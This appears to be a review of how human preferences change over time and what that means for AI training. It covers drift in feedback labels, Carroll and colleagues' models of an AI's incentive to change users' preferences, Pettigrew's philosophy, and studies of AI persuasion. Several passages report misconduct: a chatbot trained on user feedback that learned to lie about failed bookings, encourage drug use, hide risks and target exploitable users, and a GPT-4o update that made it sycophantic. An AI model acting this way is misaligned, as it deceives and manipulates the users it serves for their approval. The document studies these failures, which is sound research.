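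For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same network address on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, so the increase did not come only from stricter visitors replacing earlier ones, though that comparison used only 11,642 votes. Controlling for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts barely changed the main result, but the records do not contain the prompts themselves, so harder questions could still explain some of the increase.

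Choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, visitors who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January, with a 95% interval of ±1.9 points for the change. RLHF and DPO learn from such choices. On this evidence, giving less weight to seven-month-old comparisons would have made the estimates less precise with little or no gain in accuracy. But the stronger model's overall share of wins is a coarse measure, and it could have stayed the same even if visitors had come to prefer shorter answers on one topic and longer ones on another.

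Labels that record whether an answer is acceptable need different treatment, because the same label reflected a stricter standard in 2024 than in 2023. Chen and colleagues propose correcting these labels instead of discounting them. A developer keeps some unchanged models in every round of judging, measures how verdicts on them drift, and subtracts that drift from the verdicts on other models. In a test on 18 frequently judged models, the correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction serves the same purpose as an anchor set and keeps old labels useful. If users' needs have really risen, though, a developer who wants to satisfy current users should keep the stricter standard.

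Another solution is to turn drifting scores into comparisons before training. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people score an AI agent's behaviour while they watch it. Because their standards change over time, the method compares only scores given within the same five-second window. Ten scores yield 45 pairs, and the method ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale.

Better tests of discounting would need real comparisons spanning many years. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments that people had made for their own purposes, such as accepting a scientific paper or voting for a joke. If such judgments were dated, researchers could train a model on earlier years, with and without discounting, and test it on later ones. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgments at more than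 one time, because a person who rates an answer immediately does not yet know how acting on it will turn out.

### Forgetting only what has changed

NS-DPO applies the same discount to every subject, even those where preferences are stable. This matters most for rare subjects. Suppose one comparison in a hundred concerns how to answer a user in crisis, and people's views on this never change. With 100 comparisons in each of 100 steps, DPO learns from 100 comparisons on the subject, while the effective number for NS-DPO is about 39 when γ is 0.95 and 9 when γ is 0.8. A developer could use a separate discount for each subject, but would first need enough data to tell which preferences had shifted.

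*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses prediction errors to decide what to forget. A small network predicts how a user will rate several candidate responses, then chooses one to show. The system also tracks how certain it is about different features of a response. When its error in predicting a rating exceeds its recent average error for that user, it becomes less certain about the features of that response only. If a user starts to prefer long answers, the system can relearn their taste in length without relearning their taste in formality.

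A test of PEARL used ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models, with simulated reversals of some users' preferences. PEARL scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods based on windows or uniform discounting. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating.

A single rating moves PEARL's error estimate at least 70% of the way to the new level of error, which is a problem if a surprising rating is only noise. If ratings vary as much as the answers did in the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, false signals would be common, although accurate predictions afterwards bring the estimate back down. PEARL also leaves the language models unchanged, so if all the candidate responses reflect an outdated preference, choosing among them cannot correct for that.

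Continual preference learning addresses the opposite risk, that training on new preferences will erase old ones that still hold. To avoid retraining a model from scratch whenever new feedback arrives, *COPR* (2023) estimates the best model for the earlier preferences and penalises the updated model for moving away from it. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than other continual-learning methods when new tasks and domains were added one after another. A later version, *COPR* (2024), also did better in assessments by people and by GPT-4. A model can learn to summarise news without forgetting how to answer questions, but it can't follow both an old preference and its opposite. When a preference reverses, the penalty pulls the model back towards the outdated one.

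### Looking up current norms

Developers can also store norms outside the model and have it consult them when it answers. *Align on the Fly* (2023) does this with 957,778 written rules, over 99% of them from Chinese law and the rest from school textbooks, professional codes and judgments about everyday situations. The system converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the rules with the most similar lists, and adds those rules to the prompt. If a law changes, the developer can replace the text without retraining the model.

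The researchers report improvements for most of the 15 models they tested on five sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 wrote two of these sets from rules in the collection being searched, so a successful search could supply the answer directly. The researchers also did not test whether the models would follow a new rule that replaced an old one. Many social norms have no official text to look up, and by the time someone writes a new norm down, most people may already have adopted it.

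When there is no written rule, a model has to infer current preferences from examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that uses examples to adapt to a new set of preferences without retraining. It uses both people's choices and how long they took to make them, because choices alone may not determine the reward function. However, *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language models tend to copy behaviour from the examples that has nothing to do with the norm they are supposed to learn.

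Even a model that has access to a user's latest preference may not act on it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with artificial six-month conversation histories in which an event in the user's life may change one of her preferences. It later includes her original preference as a tempting wrong answer. Because the benchmark records when she expressed each preference, researchers can distinguish a model that retrieved the wrong information from one that failed to update.

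## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even always acting on a user's latest preference assumes that the latest preference is the one that counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that puts this in doubt. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier instruction or her current request.

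The choice is harder if the assistant helped change Alice's mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, but at the start she would have called this manipulation.

### A reward function that the AI can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions. An MDP has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has a family of reward functions instead, one for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything about her that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her values, beliefs and mood. The rule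 for what happens next now covers the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given their present states and the AI's action a. Because this probability depends on the action, the AI can affect which reward function the person has next. The same person may also score a step differently in different cognitive states.

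In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, while doing nothing lets him return to his original state.

| Action | Score from Bob in his original state | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

In his original state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policies under his two reward functions are opposites.

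One option is real-time reward, which scores each step according to the person's cognitive state at that step. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob judges it in his original state, and each later one scores +100. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. A system that maximises real-time reward over more than two steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

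Someone might object that if the conversion is so bad, Bob's original score for it should be far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this would let the original Bob set his score strategically, to cancel whatever he would later gain. As a conspiracy theorist, he could raise his own scores in response, and the two versions of Bob would keep adjusting their scores forever.

The same reward numbers also fit a case in which influence may be welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired. Any formula that picks an action from the reward numbers alone must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it cannot be right in both cases if the right thing is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

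One could object that the description leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the person comes to believe something false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the world, and using a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't avoid the problem either. An engineer would still have to decide which cognitive state to use in evaluating each step, and the most natural choice gives real-time reward again.

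### How the planning horizon affects influence

Researchers need a baseline to judge whether a system influenced someone. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction baseline, which is how her reward functions would have evolved if the system had done nothing. Estimating this for a real person is a separate problem. A policy influences her if it changes how likely her reward functions are to evolve in particular ways, compared with the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences her. This definition includes side effects, so an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

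The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Some researchers recommend short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others suggest that longer ones can remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues show that both can be right, because the horizon matters in three ways.

A system trained over a longer horizon can learn more ways to influence people. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained over five steps can't learn to do it.

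A longer horizon also gives influence more time to gain back the reward it loses at first, as in Bob's case. The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this for real-time reward. It assumes a finite setting with two reward functions, no randomness, and a change in the person that can't be undone. Suppose that after the change, some policy earns more per step on average than any policy could have earned without it. Then the best policies will always influence the person if the horizon is long enough, because causing the change loses a fixed amount of reward while the advantage keeps accumulating. Even making the person slightly easier to please is enough. For example, if influence loses 1,000 points and then gains one point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

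Finally, a longer horizon can reveal the downsides of influencing users. In another example, a news recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at first but disillusions the user, who then gives lower rewards. With a horizon of one step, the system always picks clickbait for a user who still trusts it, but over a longer horizon these lower rewards make ordinary news the better choice. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason.

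Because these effects can oppose each other, lengthening or shortening the horizon does not reliably make a system safer. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third and one less in each step after that. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A real system could also influence people in several ways at once. A developer who lengthened the horizon to eliminate clickbait might give the system enough time to learn how to make people addicted.

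Keeping the horizon short is difficult. A recommender might choose one video at a time but base each choice on a prediction of how long the user's whole session will last. If the company regularly retrains the predictor on new sessions, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this under simplified conditions. In practice, inaccurate predictions and changing audiences could weaken the effect.

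### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which specifies whose judgment counts. In the table, "total reward" means the sum over all steps.

| Objective | What it maximises | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total reward, with each step scored by the person's cognitive state at that step | The person living through a moment seems the best judge of it | It pays to turn people into ones who give higher scores |
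| Final reward | Total reward, with every step scored by the cognitive state at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence can pay even over one step |
| Initial reward | Total reward, with every step scored by the cognitive state at the start | If later preferences don't count, there seems to be no reason to change them | It locks in early preferences and can still lead to influence |
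| Natural-shifts reward | Total reward, with each step scored by the cognitive states the person would probably have had without the AI | People's development counts, but only as it would have happened anyway | The AI can't help people develop better than they would alone, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's evolution unchanged | It rules out influence by definition | It also rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
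| Myopic reward | The reward for the current step, scored by the current cognitive state | The system can't plan to exploit later changes | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Total reward, with every step scored by one chosen cognitive state | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to choose, and influence away from the chosen state can still pay |
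| ParetoUD | No single total; it selects a policy that every reachable reward function rates at least as highly as inaction, and that can't be improved for one without making another worse off | No version of the person is worse off than without the AI | A single dissenting version can block an action, which may leave only inaction |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the requirement that a policy score at least as well as inaction under every reachable reward function. The next table shows what each objective recommends for Bob, for the clickbait recommender, and for Derek, a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike being one.

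| Objective | Bob, starting in his original state | Derek | News recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
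| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait while he trusts the system |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Apart from privileged reward, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid bad influence in all three cases, and both do so by making the system do nothing every time. In the example, doing nothing means showing ordinary news. Diana's results would match Bob's, so the objectives that protect Bob would also stop the system from getting Diana off the couch.

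Maximizing real-time reward can even lead to actions that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a woman scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in an altered state. She prefers inaction in both states, but over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

A defender of real-time reward could conclude from her extra 20 points that she is happier in the altered state, but only if a point means the same thing in both states. The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF can't show that. The gap between her two scores is 5 in both states, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices before and after the change, and the comparisons would not reveal the extra 20 points. Thumbs-up ratings or time spent on a website might reflect them, but those measures could also rise for reasons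 unrelated to her welfare.

Initial reward avoids that comparison but can cause lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a developer records his preferences, the best policy by this measure is to keep him one. If he returned to his original state by chance, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Recording his preferences again every few months would not necessarily help, because the chatbot's influence might have led him to express the same ones by then.

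Derek's case shows that optimising initial reward can also change a person. His original reward function favours a life of poetry, so the assistant pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he would now score every step at −10. Living that life changes what he wants, though the assistant does not aim for this. Optimising natural-shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept wanting a life of poetry if the assistant had left him alone.

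ParetoUD protects every version of the person, but this can leave inaction as the AI's only option. Over three steps, Bob in his original state scores inaction at 30. Each act of influence lowers that score by 110, so ParetoUD rules out any policy that includes one. ParetoUD does allow some influence in other cases. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Which career Taylor thinks is better depends on the one chosen, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

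Real people could change in far more ways than Taylor, and under ParetoUD any reward function that the AI could bring about can rule out a policy. This includes those that only an abusive policy would produce, even if the AI never follows that policy. If an assistant could in principle turn a student against education, the student's hypothetical hostility would count against helping her study. A developer could exclude such cases, but would then have to judge which changes are legitimate, a judgment ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

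These examples are small and use numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change, both of which a real system would have to estimate. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the objectives disagree even with perfect information.

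### Philosophers on choosing for changing selves

Philosophers have long asked the same question about people's own decisions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes desires that a person wants fulfilled only if she still has them from desires that she wants fulfilled even if she loses them. Someone who plans to swim this evening may want to do so only if she still feels like it then. A young man who wants to be a poet may want to be one at forty even if he has lost the desire by then. If he does lose it, it is at least debatable whether his earlier desire still gives him a reason to write.

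On Parfit's present-aim theory, a person should be guided by her present aims and need not give special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues regard this as roughly equivalent to initial reward, perhaps with the starting point updated each time she makes a new plan. One drawback is that she may neglect values she can be almost certain of acquiring. On the self-interest theory, which Parfit also discusses, she should do what is best for her in the long run, even against her present desires. But if her values will change, she first needs to know which of them determine what is best. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a whole life from outside time, because people always judge from a particular moment.

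An alternative is to deny that basic preferences change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that no significant behaviour had been explained by changing tastes. On their view, apparent changes in taste come from changes in people's circumstances. That may be a useful simplification in economics, but Carroll and colleagues reply that ignoring influence on preferences is risky for an AI system, because standard objectives may reward such influence whether or not anyone has modelled it.

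Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers this and other existing solutions before defending his own, which treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and combines their judgments. The University of Bristol's description of the project compares this to combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea levels. In his account, the value of an outcome is a weighted average of the values that the different selves give it, and the person compares her options using these averages and her present estimates of probability.

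Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She now values life as a parent at 4 and life without children at 6. If she became a parent, she would value that life at 9. If she didn't, she would still value her life at 6, so life without children scores 6 however her present and future selves are weighted. Parenthood scores 6.5 if the two selves count equally, but 5.5 if her present self has 70% of the weight. It scores higher than life without children only if her present self has less than 60% of the weight. The result also depends on how likely her values are to change. If there is only a 50% chance that parenthood would change them, its score with equal weights falls to 5.25.

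*Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post that summarises the argument, gives a moral reason for counting the preferences of a person's past and future selves. Her decisions affect her future selves, so she seems to owe them some consideration. She may also owe something to her past selves if their sacrifices put her where she is now. She may still give her present values somewhat more weight.

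Setting the weights is the obvious difficulty, and most of Pettigrew's project concerns it. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who chooses new weights at each decision may abandon plans halfway through, even if the weights are reasonable each time. Like real-time reward, weighted averaging also assumes that different selves use the same scale.

Pettigrew answers a more technical objection, that the result can depend on how much detail one uses to describe the options. A person's past self might have rated "moving abroad" poorly because she expected to be lonely there, while her present self thinks loneliness unlikely. Averaging their ratings of the move would mix an outdated belief with a difference in values. Pettigrew therefore averages only the values that the selves give to fully described situations, which specify everything that any of them cares about. He then weights each situation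 by how likely the present self thinks it is. An AI assistant would need much more detailed information to do this than a choice between two answers provides.

Weighted averaging is especially vulnerable if the AI can create the future selves. Suppose the weights depend on how long each self exists, and the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for three steps. He spends one step in his original state, which rates this at −300, and two as a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +300. The weighted average is +100, compared with +30 if the system had left him alone. The longer he remains a conspiracy theorist, the less his original objection counts. A developer could give less weight to selves produced by manipulation, but the theory would need a separate account of which changes count as manipulation.

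L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Carroll and colleagues summarise Paul as concluding that choices that change the self have no rational basis. Under Pettigrew's framework, though, a person who doesn't know how she will value parenthood can still assign probabilities to the possibilities and average over them. Paul did not find this convincing, but Carroll and colleagues consider it significant progress. An assistant could help estimate the probabilities from data about other parents, but the data would not settle how much a user's future self should count relative to her present one.

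Pettigrew has also proposed a test for nudges that requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this requirement to long series of actions and to every reward function the person could come to have. Pettigrew's test is easier to meet because it excludes reward functions the person could have developed but didn't.

### What current training methods reward

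Anyone who trains a system on human feedback takes a position on whose judgment counts, usually without intending to. Carroll and colleagues offer their interpretation of which objective each of several methods most resembles, though the developers did not describe their methods this way.

| Training method | Most similar objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement | Real-time | Each click reflects the user's state at that moment |
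| Standard RLHF, treating each word or word fragment as a step | Final | Annotators judge an answer after reading all of it |
| Standard RLHF, treating each whole answer as a step | Myopic | Training counts only the reward for the next answer |
| Training over long conversations with a fixed reward model | Initial | The reward model reflects preferences recorded beforehand |
| Training over long conversations with a rating after every answer | Real-time | The user rates each answer in her state at the time |
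| Methods that try to remove cognitive biases from people's choices | Privileged | One corrected set of preferences judges everything |

The comparison includes standard RLHF twice, so it depends partly on what counts as a step. It also relies on idealised assumptions, for example that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes and that different people change in the same way. In practice, a reward model combines judgments that many people made at many times. Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that such an arbitrary mixture would strike the right balance between a person's different selves. In standard RLHF, the model also has an incentive to influence the judgment of paid annotators rather than users.

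When users provide the feedback, the incentive applies to the people the system is supposed to help. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when language models train on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, played by copies of the same model or by GPT-4o-mini, who gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. For training, they used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

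They created four kinds of conversation in which they expected harmful behaviour to earn approval. When every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds.

- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave higher ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, users who could not see the error rated the chatbot poorly for admitting it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to make them doubt whether they wanted to travel.
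- Other users were undecided about a harmful action. If they took it, they had a good experience and might rate the chatbot more highly later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.
- On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to have, however extreme.

The researchers then changed the first kind of conversation so that most users gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while treating the others appropriately. This was the best way to win approval, because the two groups rewarded opposite answers. An average over all users would hardly have shown the harm.

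Two countermeasures had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead. When researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

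Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour, so the result was not limited to one small model. But the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations with undecided users were unrealistic. They also trained the models over only one or two turns, because training over as many as ten was unstable. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the slow influence that Theorem 1 predicts for long horizons.

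They also provide more evidence about gaming feedback than about changing preferences. Some users already wanted drugs, and the users whose bookings failed had false beliefs. Only the conversations with undecided users and the attempts to discourage travellers from taking their trips come close to changing what someone wants.

OpenAI described a related problem the following year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

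The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several changes arrived at once, including ones involving memory and newer data, we can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

The checks before release shared some of the training's weaknesses. The new model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Like the new reward signal, the trial relied on people's short-term approval, so it was unlikely to catch a model that had become too good at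 winning approval.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that training on approval can make a real product more agreeable than its developers intended. It doesn't show that the model learned to change users' preferences or that it did change them, which would require measurements of the users themselves.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This is the same remedy as lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait, and it could work for the same reason if users eventually tire of flattery. But a system can also produce long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people. Alice was satisfied once her assistant had talked her out of worrying about her health, and a measure of long-term satisfaction would have counted that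 as a success.

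## How much AI systems change people's values

To find out whether an AI system has changed what people value, researchers have to measure the same people's values before and after they use it, and again later to see whether any change lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read about eight acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

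### Five minutes of moral argument

For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. If she had rated the act above 5, it argued for leniency, for example by citing the motives of the person who did it or the pressure he was under. If she had rated it below 5, it argued for a stricter view, for example by citing foreseeable harm. If she had rated it exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The other four acts were controls, for which a different chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs.

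| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings in the strict and lenient conditions moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, while the control ratings did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation.

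The paper reports the size of each shift as Cohen's d, which divides the average change by a measure of spread. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The strict condition had a d of 1.58 just after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later (2.07 in the abstract), and the lenient condition had 0.83 and 1.05. These figures make the shifts look bigger than they were because each condition includes only ratings from one side of the scale, which narrows the spread. Dividing the immediate shifts by the spread of the control ratings gives roughly 1.0 for the strict condition and 0.4 for the lenient one.

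The first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed people, so it nearly always pushed them towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own, since some are extreme by chance. To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group moved during the session, so the immediate effect looks real.

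The two-week effect is less certain. Control ratings that started above 5 fell significantly between the end of the session and the follow-up, while those in the lenient condition held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the control ratings were moving closer to the lenient ones, so part of the difference from the first rating would have appeared without any persuasion. A better check would compare the total two-week change in the lenient condition with the change in control ratings that also started above 5. The published checks only cover the two parts of that period separately.

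Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but the evidence is indirect. Someone could easily notice that a chatbot was defending the manager and still like it as much as one that chatted about pets.

It is also unclear whether the participants' values changed. A person may judge the manager less harshly because she now imagines that he was under pressure, while disapproving of favouritism as much as before. If her values had changed, her judgments of other acts that she never discussed should have changed too, but the experiment did not measure those judgments. We might also expect a change in values to affect how much punishment she thought the manager deserved. Across both directions, the chatbot had a modest initial effect on punishment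 ratings that disappeared within two weeks, although in the strict condition alone, ratings were higher at the follow-up than at the start. The control conversations never touched on the acts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about an act for five minutes.

### Policy attitudes and donations

Much larger experiments show that AI systems can be very persuasive, although these experiments measured attitudes and donations, not values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human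 or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
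| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI was still more persuasive. Of the people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that many people changed their beliefs about the policies, and such a change can reverse an attitude without affecting values.

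In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is stronger evidence of practical influence than a change on a rating scale, because the donors gave up money. But it doesn't necessarily show that their values changed, since a donor may already have cared about children and only needed a reason to give that day.

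The researchers took the second attitude rating straight after the conversation, so these results don't show how long the shifts lasted. Changes in factual belief can last. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In all these studies, the researchers chose the goal of the conversation and instructed the AI to pursue it. The results therefore show what an AI can do when someone wants it to persuade, which is different from what an ordinary assistant does.

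### Handing over moral judgments in everyday use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest.

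The researchers define a person's value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning that it does not fit her deeper principles. Transcripts rarely reveal those principles, so the researchers instead measured value judgment distortion potential, which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, whose values could then displace hers. This measure does not include the criteria that determine whether such influence is manipulation. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, and the last column applies them to 1.5 million conversations.

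| Level | Typical behaviour | Rate | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps authority over her own | 1 in 70 | 21,000 |
| Moderate | She regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 | 7,100 |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 700 |

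In the moderate and severe cases, Claude often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic", or told the user what to do about a relationship. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, the user sought out the influence, and nobody had told the assistant which way to influence them.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's judgment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users said things, such as expressions of regret, that suggested their judgment had actually been distorted. People who give ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the pattern suggests that training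 on immediate approval could encourage an assistant to make moral judgments for people.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models would have that effect. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So this reward model did not strongly reward such behaviour, but training with it would not remove the behaviour either.

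In the main sample, the researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, but none of value judgments. The method could still have missed changes in users' values, because it counts a case only if the user reveals it in the same conversation. A user who has fully adopted Claude's standards has no reason to regret it, so the people whose values changed the most might be the hardest to find.

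More accurate classification would not solve this problem, because a single transcript does not show what the user valued before, what she will value next month or what she would have concluded if she had asked a friend. It also can't show whether a new opinion of her partner reflects different values or a different interpretation of his behaviour.

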